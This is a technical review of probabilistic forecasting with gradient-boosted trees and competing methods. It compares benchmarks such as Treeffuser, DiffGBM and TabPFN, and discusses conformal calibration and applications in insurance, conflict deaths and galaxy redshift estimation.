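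To draw a sample, the algorithm starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in about 50 steps. At each step, it moves the value along the predicted slope and adds a little new noise. When σ drops from 5 to 4, for example, a value of 55 moves up by about (25 − 16) · 0.93/5 = 1.7, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The samples end up near 40 or 60, depending on the random numbers drawn along the way.

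With several outcomes, the method trains one boosted model for each and gives every model all the noisy outcomes as inputs. The samples can therefore reflect the dependence between the outcomes without a copula or a joint normal distribution.

Treeffuser's main drawback is that it has no formula for the density. Every probability or quantile has to be estimated from samples, so an estimate of the 0.99 quantile from 100 samples depends on the largest one or two. Sampling is also slow. On a table of 112,000 sales records, training took 53 seconds on a laptop, and drawing one sample for each of 10,000 test cases took 2.5 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 samples per case would take about 42 minutes.

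In the original benchmark, Treeffuser had the lowest CRPS on nine of ten datasets, counting one tie. With its default settings, it beat all the other methods on seven. On the tenth dataset, Kin8nm, an ensemble of neural networks did much better, scoring 0.036 to Treeffuser's 0.059. Some of the margins overstate Treeffuser's advantage. On the bike-sharing data, Beltran-Velez and colleagues report a CRPS of 71.5 for NGBoost and 16.0 for Treeffuser, but Angelim later measured 17.6 and 16.3 on what appears to be the same data. NGBoost's poor score in the first comparison was probably due to its settings.

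The theory requires a continuous outcome, but the method also worked on counts. On daily sales of 1,000 Walmart products, many of which sold nothing on most days, its CRPS was 0.644, compared with 0.686 for NGBoost with a Poisson distribution.

### Noise that suits trees

Researchers developed diffusion for neural networks, and some of its usual settings work poorly with trees. Koemen (2026), in *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression*, traces the problem to the limited number of bins in boosting software. The software sorts each feature into bins, often 255 of them, and trees can split only between bins. Treeffuser puts the noisy outcomes from all noise levels into one column, so the same bins must separate 59 dollars from 60 when there is little noise and cover a far wider range when there is a lot.

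Koemen's program, DiffGBM, offers several remedies and tunes them for each dataset:

- Rescaling the noisy outcome and the target so that they have a similar range at every noise level.
- Subtracting a boosted forecast of the mean first, so that the diffusion only has to model what remains.
- Choosing which noise levels appear most often in the training data, and adding the logarithm of the noise level as a feature.
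- Using more bins.

DiffGBM can also use flow matching, which replaces the noisy path with a smooth one. In the simplest version, a standardized outcome y and a normal random number z are the two ends of a straight line:

$$y_t=(1-t)\,y+t\,z,\qquad \text{velocity}=\frac{dy_t}{dt}=z-y.$$

The trees predict the average velocity from $y_t$, t and x. To draw a sample, the algorithm starts with a random z at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0 without adding noise. If the outcome were always 0.5 and z were −1, the velocity would be −1.5 throughout, and five equal steps would each add 0.3, ending exactly at 0.5. With real distributions the path curves, but a few steps are often still enough.

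Before DiffGBM, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Fatras and Kachman (2024) trained trees to predict such velocities to generate whole rows of artificial data and fill in missing values. Their method trains a separate model for every column and noise level, whereas DiffGBM trains one model per outcome and uses t as a feature.

Koemen compared the methods on eleven datasets. The skill in the table is the fraction by which a method's CRPS is lower than that of a forecast that ignores the features. The times are for 200 samples per test case, averaged over ten of the datasets.

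| Method | CRPS skill | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|
| Treeffuser as published | 0.699 | 183 seconds |
| DiffGBM, diffusion | 0.725 | 296 seconds |
| DiffGBM, flow matching | 0.707 | 35 seconds |

The diffusion version beat the published Treeffuser on all eleven datasets. Both used the same sampler and 40 tuning trials, and the new version's search space included the published settings. This is therefore good evidence that the settings matter, though the datasets were fairly small tables with a single outcome.

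Flow matching was faster, and the coverage of its 90% intervals was closer to 90%. Its average skill was also higher, but it beat the published Treeffuser on six datasets and lost on five, including the four largest. Koemen suspects that the separate forecast of the mean, whose settings stayed fixed in this version, limits its skill on datasets large enough for the main model to learn the mean itself.

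Removing the noise from an existing diffusion sampler to make it faster can lower its skill. With the published Treeffuser model, a 25-step sampler without noise reduced the skill from 0.670 to 0.629 on ten datasets. With a fixed number of bins, rescaling helped the most among the remedies for diffusion. It raised the skill from 0.646 to 0.680 after the mean had been subtracted. Tuning selected rescaling on ten of the eleven datasets. The exception was a large set of CT scans whose outcome is almost fully predictable from the features. There, it worked better to predict the noise as in the original Treeffuser, but with finer bins.

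## Accuracy and calibration compared

Researchers usually test a new method against a few rivals of their own choosing, so results from different papers are hard to combine. Two comparisons from 2026 test many of the boosted methods on the same datasets, but each also tests its author's own method.

### Boosted methods on the same data

Angelim compared Flow Partition Trees with other tree-based methods on ten datasets with 768 to 45,730 cases. He used five-fold cross-validation and tuned the methods to minimise the CRPS, with up to 100 trials or 20 minutes in each fold. He ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so 1 is the best possible score and 10 the worst. The table leaves out two methods that don't use boosting.

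| Method | CRPS | Log score | Calibration error | Seconds to predict a test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Partition Trees | 2.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Treeffuser | 2.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 169.3 |
| Flow Partition Trees, untuned | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| CatBoost, stopped on squared error | 3.8 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.04 |
| NGBoost | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| CatBoost, stopped on log score | 6.3 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
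| LinCDE | 7.8 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Conditional tree flows | 8.3 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Flow Partition Trees' first place in average CRPS rank is weak evidence that it is more accurate than Treeffuser, which had a lower CRPS on six of the ten datasets. Treeffuser's average rank is worse because it came fourth on three of the other four, while Flow Partition Trees never came lower than third. Angelim's significance tests found no significant difference between Flow Partition Trees and either Treeffuser or the CatBoost version that stopped on squared error, although tests on ten datasets can easily miss a real difference.

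The gap with NGBoost is more consistent. NGBoost's CRPS was higher than that of Flow Partition Trees on every dataset, by 4% to 26%.

Some details of the setup favoured the new method. Flow Partition Trees used CRPS, the main score in the comparison, to set the number of boosting rounds, while the two CatBoost versions used other measures. LinCDE ran without first subtracting an estimate of each case's mean, a step that helped it in Gao and Hastie's simulation when the distributions lay far apart. This omission may partly explain LinCDE's low rank; its CRPS on the bike-sharing data was twice that of Flow Partition Trees. Treeffuser's log score is also uncertain, because Angelim had to estimate a density from only 100 samples per case.

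In Koemen's tests on eleven datasets, no rival matched the average CRPS skill of his own DiffGBM, 0.725. These are the results for the other main methods, where higher skill is better:

| Method | CRPS skill | Error in coverage of 90% intervals | Seconds to train and predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treeffuser | 0.699 | 4.7 points | 196 |
| Boosted quantiles (LightGBM) | 0.694 | 4.5 points | 70 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.685 | 3.6 points | 46 |
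| iBUG | 0.679 | 5.2 points | 4 |
| CatBoost | 0.666 | 8.0 points | 2 |
| NGBoost | 0.626 | 11.1 points | 8 |

Treeffuser scored better than NGBoost and CatBoost in both comparisons, where those two models forecast normal distributions. Koemen's comparison also includes ordinary boosted quantiles, which Angelim's leaves out. They scored within 0.005 of Treeffuser, and almost all of their running time was training. Prediction took 0.3 seconds, while Treeffuser took about three minutes to draw its samples. This is a strong argument for the older quantile method for anyone who has to forecast many cases quickly.

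### Why the order depends on the score

The two CatBoost versions in Angelim's comparison show how much the choice of score can matter. Both forecast a normal distribution and were tuned by CRPS, but one stopped boosting when the log score on held-out data stopped improving, and the other when the squared error did. The second was also tuned over a wider range of settings. On the concrete strength data, the squared-error version had the best CRPS of all the methods (2.20, against 2.76 for the other version) but the worst log score (6.35, against 3.18).

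The likely reason is that the mean keeps improving for many rounds after the standard deviation has begun to overfit. Squared error depends only on the mean, so it keeps falling during those rounds and gives no reason to stop. By the time the mean stops improving, the forecasts are too narrow, which the log score penalizes far more than the CRPS does. Suppose the price of a bicycle is normal with standard deviation 10, and a forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 5. Its expected CRPS is only 8% above the best possible value, so a modest improvement in the mean can make up for it. The expected log score is worse by 0.81, and the 90% interval contains the price only 59% of the time. If a demand forecast were too narrow by the same factor, a shop that ordered its 0.9 quantile would actually order the 0.74 quantile of demand.

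Conditional tree flows, by contrast, had the lowest calibration error on almost every dataset but nearly the worst CRPS. Like the climatological forecaster's, their forecasts are well calibrated but provide little information about individual cases.

Untuned Flow Partition Trees did better on the log score than the tuned version, as one would expect when tuning minimises a different score. Tuning lowered the CRPS by a median of only 1.6% and raised the average fitting time from 41 seconds to more than 17 minutes.

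### Simulations with a known answer

The true distribution is unknown for real data, so a score can't show how far a forecast is from the best possible one. Angelim therefore also ran simulations in 28 settings. The outcome was a smooth function of several features plus symmetric noise, whose spread depended on one feature in most settings. He varied the strength of the signal, the heaviness of the tails, the number of relevant and irrelevant features, and the number of training cases.

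Flow Partition Trees had the lowest CRPS in 26 settings. CatBoost had the lowest when there were no irrelevant features, and Treeffuser when there were 100. Flow Partition Trees' median lead over Treeffuser was only 1.1%, and in 22 settings the margin of error for the difference included zero. For an outcome with variance 1, raising the number of training cases from 500 to 10,000 cut the gap between Flow Partition Trees' CRPS and that of the true distribution from 0.073 to 0.009.

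The nominal 90% intervals of Flow Partition Trees and Treeffuser both covered 87.4% of outcomes on average, while CatBoost's covered 69.2%. CatBoost's use of a normal distribution does not explain its low coverage, because normal intervals with the correct mean and standard deviation would cover between 90% and 94% of outcomes in all of these settings. This was again the version that used squared error to decide when to stop training, so the result is evidence against that stopping rule more than against CatBoost.

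None of the simulated distributions was skewed or had two peaks. Flexible methods should improve most on a normal forecast in those cases, so the simulations may understate their advantage.

### Networks trained on other tables

The strongest rivals of boosted trees are now tabular foundation models. A boosted model is trained from scratch on each new table, while a tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. Given past bicycle sales and a new bicycle's features, the network returns a distribution for the new bicycle's price without further training. TabPFN gives a probability for each of many price bins, and TabICLv2 gives a set of quantiles.

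In the October 2026 version of *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell and colleagues compared 51 models on 101 datasets, with at most 2,400 training cases in each. The table shows average ranks, from 1 to 51. The interval score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times how far the outcome falls outside it, so the score penalizes both wide intervals and misses.

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | Squared error |
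|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular (pretrained) | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| RealMLP, a tuned neural network | 25.7 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| CatBoost, quantiles | 36.6 | 40.9 | 33.7 |
| XGBoost, vector leaves | 39.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 |
| NGBoost | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| XGBoostLSS, normal | 42.1 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| FlexCode with XGBoost | 42.3 | 45.6 | 45.4 |

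The pretrained models are clearly ahead on every score. Among the boosted methods, CatBoost's quantiles lead on CRPS, but NGBoost does better on the interval score.

However, the ranks exaggerate the size of the gap. Twenty of the 51 entries are versions of a single TabPFN model that the researchers fine-tuned with different losses, so a boosted model that is slightly worse than that model on a dataset can drop more than 20 places. Landsgesell and colleagues also report an effect size, which is "negligible" for CatBoost, NGBoost and XGBoost with vector leaves. But this doesn't show that the gap is small, because they calculated it from scores in each dataset's own units, and scores for house prices and chemical concentrations can't sensibly be averaged together.

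Tuning may account for part of the gap. RealMLP's average rank on CRPS improved from 34.5 with default settings to 25.7 after tuning, but the table includes only one version of each boosted method. A gain of that size would still leave the boosted methods well behind.

In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) varied the amount of training data on 39 datasets. They ranked the methods by the squared-error density loss, which FlexCode also uses. The only boosting method in their main comparison was XGBoost, which they used to predict 49 quantiles and tuned with eight random configurations.

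| Training cases | Datasets | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICLv2 | Best method without pretraining | Datasets on which a pretrained model was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 (linear model, Student's t) | 32 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 8.4 (normalizing flow) | 36 |
| 20,000 | 16 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 (normalizing flow) | 12 |

The boosted quantiles had an average rank of 9.1 with 1,000 cases. The pretrained models' lead shrank at 20,000 cases, which suggests that pretraining on other tables matters less when the table is large. But only 16 datasets were big enough for that test, and the different selection of datasets could explain part of the change.

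The loss also puts methods that output quantiles at a disadvantage, because small irregularities between neighbouring quantiles make the density rough. On CRPS, which needs no density, TabICLv2 had the best average rank of all the methods at 20,000 cases (1.7). This roughness probably affects the boosted quantiles too.

TabPFN was weaker on calibration. It was among the best calibrated methods with 50 training cases, but from 5,000 cases on it ranked in the middle. The best calibrated were usually mixture density networks, which are neural networks that forecast a mixture of normal distributions. TabPFN also did worse than a simpler network on a dataset of shop purchases whose outcomes cluster at certain values, and still did at 20,000 cases.

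### Large tables, speed and cost

These results apply mostly to small tables. Landsgesell and colleagues limited each dataset to 3,000 cases, training and test cases together. They concede that this may slightly favour pretrained models, because boosted trees can't benefit from the rest of a large dataset. When they repeated the benchmark with limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 cases, the rankings of the 51 models were highly correlated across all four sizes. This shows that the order doesn't depend on the exact limit, but even at the largest limit the models trained on only about 6,400 cases. A high correlation over all 51 models could also hide changes among the few boosted ones.

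Izbicki and Rodrigues ran the only test on a much larger table, estimating the distances of about 500,000 galaxies from their brightness in five colour bands. With 50,000 training cases, the most it could process, TabPFN-2.5 had a lower loss than any rival, including those that used all 500,000. It took 39 seconds, and the strongest rival, a normalizing flow, took about 19 minutes, but these times are hard to compare because TabPFN-2.5 ran on a graphics processor and the flow ran on an ordinary one.

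This is good evidence that pretrained models need fewer examples, but weaker evidence about the limits of boosting. The test ran FlexZBoost, the boosted method that astronomers use, with 100 trees of at most four levels for each wave, regardless of table size. A model that small can't make much use of ten times more data. The table also has very few features. On medical scans with 384 features, both versions of TabPFN ran out of memory at 20,000 training cases on a 16-gigabyte graphics processor, though TabICLv2 still worked.

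A boosted model also has a practical advantage once it is trained, because it only has to pass each case through its trees to make a forecast. In Angelim's tests, CatBoost predicted a whole test set in a few hundredths of a second without a graphics processor. A pretrained model has to use the training cases when it forecasts. None of the four studies measured what this would cost a company with millions of past sales and millions of forecasts a day, so they don't show which approach is cheaper at that scale.

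Neither benchmark of pretrained models includes Treeffuser, DiffGBM, Flow Partition Trees or parallel gradient boosting. Both include boosted quantiles, which did far worse than the pretrained models. In Koemen's tests, Treeffuser was only slightly more accurate than boosted quantiles, so the newer boosted methods seem unlikely to match the pretrained models on small tables, but nobody has tested this directly.

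### Correcting intervals with conformal prediction

If a model's 90% intervals cover only 69% of outcomes, one can widen them afterwards. Conformal prediction is a way to choose how much, and it comes with a guarantee. As Koemen notes, it works on top of any model. A common version for intervals has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, measure how far the outcome lies outside the forecast interval from l to u. The distance is negative if the outcome is inside:

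$$s_i=\max\big\{\,l(x_i)-y_i,\;\;y_i-u(x_i)\,\big\}.$$

3. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) times the desired coverage, rounded up.
4. Extend both ends of every new interval by this distance.

Suppose the shop has 80% intervals for nine calibration bicycles. One has an interval of 25 to 55 dollars and sold for 61, so its distance is 6. Another has an interval of 30 to 60 and sold for 42, which gives −12. The nine distances in order are

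$$-12,\;-9,\;-7,\;-4,\;-2,\;1,\;3,\;6,\;15.$$

Only five of the nine prices were inside their intervals. For 80% coverage, k is 10 · 0.8 = 8, and the eighth distance is 6. A new interval of 40 to 70 dollars therefore becomes 34 to 76.

If the new bicycle comes from the same population as the nine calibration bicycles, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The corrected interval misses the price only if that distance is one of the two largest, so the interval covers the price with probability 8/10. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the intervals will then be wide. The argument fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example because prices have risen since.

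The 80% coverage is an average over all possible calibration samples. With nine calibration cases, the actual coverage has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around 80%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is 1.3 points. A finite interval with 95% coverage requires at least 19 cases. With nine, k would be 10, and there is no tenth distance, so the interval would have to be infinite.

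### Why average coverage is not enough

The guarantee also holds only on average over all bicycles, not for each kind. Suppose half of the bicycles are new, with a standard deviation of 10 dollars around the forecast, and half are old, with a standard deviation of 40. A model that ignores this difference gives every bicycle an interval of the same width. To reach 90% coverage overall, the interval must extend 51 dollars to each side. It then covers almost all of the new bicycles' prices and 80% of the old ones'. For a new bicycle, 16 dollars to each side would have been enough for 90% coverage.

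Conformal correction can't repair such intervals, because their overall coverage is already right. Their expected interval score is 140, while intervals with the right width for each kind of bicycle would score 103. Correcting new and old bicycles separately guarantees coverage within each group. But each group then has fewer calibration cases, and no number of groups guarantees coverage for every combination of features.

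The effect on proper scores depends on what was wrong with the forecast. If one extends both ends of every 90% interval by m dollars, the width grows by 2m and the penalty for misses falls. The expected interval score changes at the rate

$$2-20\,\Pr(\text{outcome outside the interval}),$$

which is zero exactly when 10% of outcomes are outside. With plenty of calibration data, the conformal margin is therefore the best margin that is the same for every case. It helps a model whose intervals are too narrow throughout. For a model that is already calibrated, the best margin is zero, and the correction can only add noise and take data away from training. It also changes a single interval, while the CRPS and the log score depend on the whole distribution.

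In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell and colleagues used a conformal method, the program CREPES, to build new distributions from TabICLv2's predictions, and the results were much worse. The average rank on the 90% interval score worsened from 12.6 to 33.7, and to 35.8 when CREPES made the correction separately by group. They explain that TabICLv2 learned to minimise the CRPS directly, and that the conformal step spoils the distribution it had learned. This can't be the whole explanation, because the point predictions also got worse, with the rank on squared error going from 15.9 to 23.2. Perhaps the model had fewer cases to learn from.

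Results with boosted models were mixed. On the interval score, CREPES with CatBoost ranked slightly better than CatBoost's own quantiles (39.0 against 40.9), but CREPES with XGBoost ranked worse than XGBoost with vector leaves (41.2 against 36.9). Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest that some form of recalibration could help pretrained models on larger tables, where the models' calibration worsened, but they did not test this.

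### Uncertainty about the model

Conformal correction adds the same margin whether the model has seen a thousand similar bicycles or none. An ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several randomly varied models, can tell these situations apart. If model m forecasts a mean $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the average of M such forecasts has the variance

$$\sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

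The first term is the models' estimate of the noise in the outcome. The second is their disagreement, which measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three models all forecast a standard deviation of 10. For a common make of bicycle, their means are 49, 50 and 51, and the combined standard deviation is still about 10. For a rare make, their means are 35, 50 and 65, and the combined standard deviation rises to 15.8.

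Averaging also makes forecasts more accurate. When Angelim averaged nine chains of trees that differed only in their random samples of training cases, the CRPS fell on all ten datasets, by a median of 5%. In Koemen's comparison, the ensemble of neural networks had a smaller coverage error than any single boosted model in the table above. Because that ensemble also used a different kind of model, the result is only weak evidence for ensembles of trees.

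Ensembles of trees don't capture the extra uncertainty in predictions outside the range of the training data. If a thirty-year-old bicycle is older than any in the data, each tree treats it like the oldest ones there, so the models' predictions vary no more for it than for those bicycles, even though its predictions are far less reliable. An ensemble also takes several times as long to train as a single model, unless the models can be trained in parallel.

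iBUG is a much cheaper way to add a spread to an ordinary boosted model. It looks for the past cases that the model treats as most similar to the new one, and measures similarity by the number of trees in which two cases end up in the same leaf. Suppose the three most similar past sales brought 40, 50 and 60 dollars, and the model predicts 52 for the new bicycle. The standard deviation of the three prices is 8.2, so iBUG could forecast a normal distribution with mean 52 and standard deviation 8.2. In practice it uses more neighbours.

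iBUG's spread mostly reflects noise in the outcome. It can also grow where data are scarce, because the nearest neighbours are then less alike, but it doesn't measure how much the model might change if trained on other data. iBUG also has the same limitation, because it uses the trees to find the neighbours. In Koemen's tests, it was more accurate than CatBoost and NGBoost, which learn the spread during boosting, and it took only about four seconds in all.

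## Uses in insurance, conflict forecasting, astronomy and demand planning

In the four fields below, researchers have mostly scored forecast distributions against outcomes rather than used them to make decisions, such as how much stock to order or what price to set. A good score suggests that a forecast would be useful, but it doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. The agent in the travel auctions did act on its boosted distributions, although it earned more when it used only their means.

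### Insurance claims

An insurer can price a policy from two means, the expected number of claims per year and the expected cost of a claim. If a driver has 0.1 claims a year on average and the average claim costs 2,000 euros, the expected cost is 200 euros a year. The insurer does not need to estimate a distribution for this, provided that the number of claims and their cost are unrelated.

Reserves and reinsurance depend on the spread of claim costs as well as the mean. Suppose claim costs in two groups of drivers are log-normal, both with a mean of 2,000 euros, but the standard deviation of the log cost is 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other. One claim in a hundred then exceeds 12,400 euros in the first group and 21,300 euros in the second.

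Chevalier and Côté compared boosted models in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, using five public datasets on the number of claims and five on their cost. Some of the models, such as NGBoost and XGBoostLSS, predicted every parameter of a distribution. Others predicted only the mean, and the researchers added one spread parameter that was the same for every case. The baselines were a generalized linear model (GLM), which is the traditional actuarial method, and a GAMLSS model with a smooth curve for each feature.

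Policies don't all run for a full year, so the models of claim numbers have to allow for the time insured. If policy i was in force for a fraction $e_i$ of a year, the expected number of claims $\mu_i$ satisfies

$$\log\mu_i=\log e_i+f(x_i).$$

Boosting starts from $\log e_i$, where $e_i$ is the time driver $i$ is insured in years, so the trees fit only the yearly claim rate. A driver with a rate of 0.1 claims per year has 0.05 expected claims in six months.

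The table shows how much each model reduced the Poisson deviance compared with predicting the same number for everyone, so higher values are better. Poisson deviance is a form of the log score that is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Dataset | Policies | GLM | GAMLSS | NGBoost | Best boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| freMTPL | 678,013 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 22.9% | 24.9% |
| freMPL | 165,200 | 59.5% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 66.9% |
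| BelgianMTPL | 163,212 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| swauto | 62,436 | 24.5% | 26.2% | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| pg15training | 50,000 | 21.9% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

GAMLSS came within half a percentage point of the best boosted model on three of the five datasets, even though the last column favours boosting by taking the best of nine models on the test data.

A Poisson distribution has only one parameter, so these results don't show whether it helps to model the spread separately. With the negative binomial distribution, letting the parameter for extra variance depend on the features made the fit worse. The boosted models that did so had average ranks between 7.4 and 9.2 out of 11, compared with 2.6 to 5.8 for those that used one value for all policies. These ranks come from a check of whether residuals similar to PIT values were uniform, so they measure calibration more than accuracy. The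 result is plausible, though, because most policies have zero or one claim, and such counts provide little information about how variance differs between drivers.

For the cost of claims, the benefit of boosting both parameters depended on the distribution family. With a log-normal distribution, the models that did so had average CRPS ranks of 2.2 to 3.8, compared with 5.6 for both GLM and GAMLSS and 8.0 to 9.8 for the boosted models with a constant spread. The GLM also has a constant spread, so that alone can't explain why those boosted models ranked so poorly. With a gamma distribution, most of the advantage disappeared. NGBoost ranked first at 2.6, but CatBoost with a constant shape parameter came next at 3.2, and XGBoostLSS was at 6.4. The fully boosted models' intervals also had about the same coverage as those of GAMLSS.

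Features predict the cost of some insurance claims very poorly. On the freMTPL and BelgianMTPL data, no model explained even 1% of the variation in cost, so any method will forecast nearly the same wide distribution for every driver.

An insurer also needs the predicted total to be right, or its premiums won't cover its claims. The GLM's predicted total was within 1.6% of the actual number of claims on every dataset. LightGBM predicted between 12% and 54% too few claims, even after a correction meant to balance the total. LightGBM was among the most accurate models on some of the same data, so the shortfall looks more like a mistake in applying the correction than a weakness of the model.

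Chevalier and Côté came closest to testing forecasts in a decision. They combined the predicted number and cost of claims into prices for two of the portfolios and measured how well those prices separated good risks from bad ones. The best models, ordinary gradient boosting on one portfolio and CatBoost on the other, predict only means. No insurer charged these prices, so the study only scored the forecasts. Negative binomial models, which have one more parameter than Poisson models, also took longer to fit. On the largest dataset, they took 54 minutes with XGBoostLSS and over two hours with NGBoost, while LightGBM fitted a Poisson model in 20 seconds.

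### Deaths in armed conflict

Forecasting conflict is harder because the outcome is almost always zero. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly deaths in conflicts that involve a state. They divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each half a degree wide (about 55 kilometres at the equator). In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any deaths.

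A single log-normal distribution can't describe such data, because it gives no probability to zero. They therefore used a hurdle model, which splits the forecast in two:

1. A classifier, either a random forest or XGBoost, estimates the probability p(x) of at least one death.
2. A second model, trained only on squares and months with deaths, forecasts how many there will be if there are any.
3. The final forecast has 1,000 values. A share p(x) of them comes from the second model, and the rest are zeros.

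If $g(k\mid x)$ is the second model's probability of k deaths, the combined forecast is

$$\Pr(Y=0\mid x)=1-p(x),\qquad \Pr(Y=k\mid x)=p(x)\,g(k\mid x)\quad\text{for }k\ge1.$$

With p = 0.03, the forecast consists of 970 zeros and 30 positive numbers. Mittermaier and colleagues also tried a simpler way to combine the two models, multiplying every number from the second one by p, and found that it did worse. In this example, that method would turn a small chance of an attack with 100 deaths into a prediction of three deaths, and leave out zero, the most likely outcome.

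For the second model, they chose among NGBoost with a log-normal distribution, quantile regression forests and distributional random forests. They trained separate models for each forecast distance, from 3 to 14 months ahead. NGBoost had the best CRPS in cross-validation for 75% of the models that covered the whole region. They don't report the scores of the three candidates, so the size of NGBoost's advantage is unknown.

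The most likely number of deaths was zero in all but the most violent squares, so a forecast of only that number would almost never give a warning. The distribution can show that one square has a 20% chance of deaths and another 1%. The model was better at showing where violence was likely than when.

The table compares the model's CRPS with two simple forecasts. One always predicts zero deaths. The other treats the past year's monthly deaths in the square and its eight neighbours as 108 equally likely outcomes.

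| Year | Hurdle model | Always zero | Recent history nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 |

The hurdle model had the lowest CRPS every year, but its lead over the better simple forecast ranged from 10% in 2018 to 0.3% in 2022. A few extreme events dominate the later scores. The CRPS of the all-zero forecast equals the average number of deaths per square per month, so the total for 2021 was about 148,000. The squared errors for that year imply that at least 87,000 of those deaths occurred in a single square in a single month, which no method came close to predicting.

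The hurdle model's lead over the all-zero forecast was larger on a log score for ranges of deaths, such as 1 to 2 or 3 to 5, where it scored 26% to 31% lower. The forecast from recent history did much worse than either, but the comparison is unfair. To avoid infinite scores, the rules require adding one imaginary value to each of the 11 ranges, which affects a forecast with 108 values far more than one with 1,000. When every forecast value is zero and no one dies, the forecast with 108 values scores 0.127 and the one with 1,000 scores 0.014.

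To find out whether such small differences in CRPS matter, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated good forecasts and then moved some of them to the wrong squares. Misplacing 10% of the forecasts of violence raised the CRPS by 0.018 with as many violent cases as in 2018, and by 0.027 with as many as in 2023. Their best models led the best simple forecast by an average of 0.007, about the gain from placing another 3% or 4% of these forecasts correctly. The simulation doesn't show whether this lead could be due to chance. The model's lead in all six years is better evidence on that.

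They also ranked the forecasts country by country. Their model came fifth of six on CRPS across all countries, but first when they kept only countries with deaths in the year concerned. The second ranking is weak evidence, because leaving out peaceful countries removes the penalty for false alarms and so favours forecasts that overstate the risk.

The strongest result comes from a public contest run by VIEWS, a project that develops early warnings of violence. Entrants forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 before they happened, and the hurdle model came first at this level of geographical detail. Germany's foreign ministry helped fund the contest, but Mittermaier and colleagues don't report any decisions based on the forecasts.

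### Distances of galaxies

The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels from a distant galaxy. Astronomers use the amount of stretching, called the redshift (z), to work out how far away the galaxy is. Measuring redshift precisely requires a spectrum, which takes too long to collect for billions of galaxies, so large surveys estimate it from each galaxy's brightness in a few colour bands. A nearby galaxy and a very distant one can have similar colours, so the predicted distribution of z may need two peaks.

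The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is starting a survey that needs galaxies' redshifts estimated from their colours. Its researchers compared twelve estimators on simulated galaxies in *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches*. FlexZBoost, the boosted version of FlexCode, had the best squared-error density loss, at −10.60. A simpler method came close, at −10.43. It finds training galaxies with similar colours and uses their redshifts, weighted by similarity, as the forecast. FlexZBoost had an advantage because its settings were chosen to minimise this loss.

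FlexZBoost's densities had one serious fault. For 2% of the galaxies, the true redshift was so far into the tail of the predicted density that the PIT value was below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. Calibrated densities would produce such values for 0.02% of galaxies.

### Calibrated without looking at the galaxy

One of the twelve estimators, trainZ, was a deliberately useless control. It ignores a galaxy's colours and brightness and always forecasts the distribution of redshifts in the training set. Yet it beat the other eleven on the calibration measures based on PIT values.

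Like the climatological forecaster described earlier, trainZ gives the right distribution for the galaxies as a whole, so its PIT values are uniform overall but not for each kind of galaxy.

Suppose half of the galaxies are bright, with redshifts spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and half are faint, with redshifts spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. trainZ forecasts the same uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for every galaxy. The bright galaxies have PIT values between 0 and 0.5, and the faint ones between 0.5 and 1. The forecasts are badly miscalibrated for each group, but the errors cancel in the combined histogram. A separate histogram for the bright galaxies would reveal the miscalibration.

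trainZ also had the worst density loss of the twelve methods, −0.83, because its forecasts are far too wide for individual galaxies. Its good calibration depends on a representative training set, which the simulation guaranteed. Real training sets contain too many bright galaxies, because their spectra are easier to measure.

### Results on Rubin data

Zhang, Charles and colleagues (2025) ran the first test on real Rubin images in *Photometric Redshift Estimation for Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1*. They trained eight estimators on 6,778 galaxies with known redshifts and tested them on 2,905 others. The table shows six of the estimators. Errors are divided by 1 + z, and those above 0.15 count as large. The last column gives the share of galaxies each method placed in the correct one of five equal-sized distance groups. Random guessing would get 20% right.

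| Method | Typical error | Large errors | Right distance group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexZBoost | 0.028 | 11.7% | 78% |
| Neighbours matched by colour | 0.042 | 14.5% | 72% |
| Local linear models (DNF) | 0.036 | 15.2% | 70% |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 0.038 | 14.9% | 69% |
| LePhare, galaxy templates | 0.040 | 17.1% | 63% |
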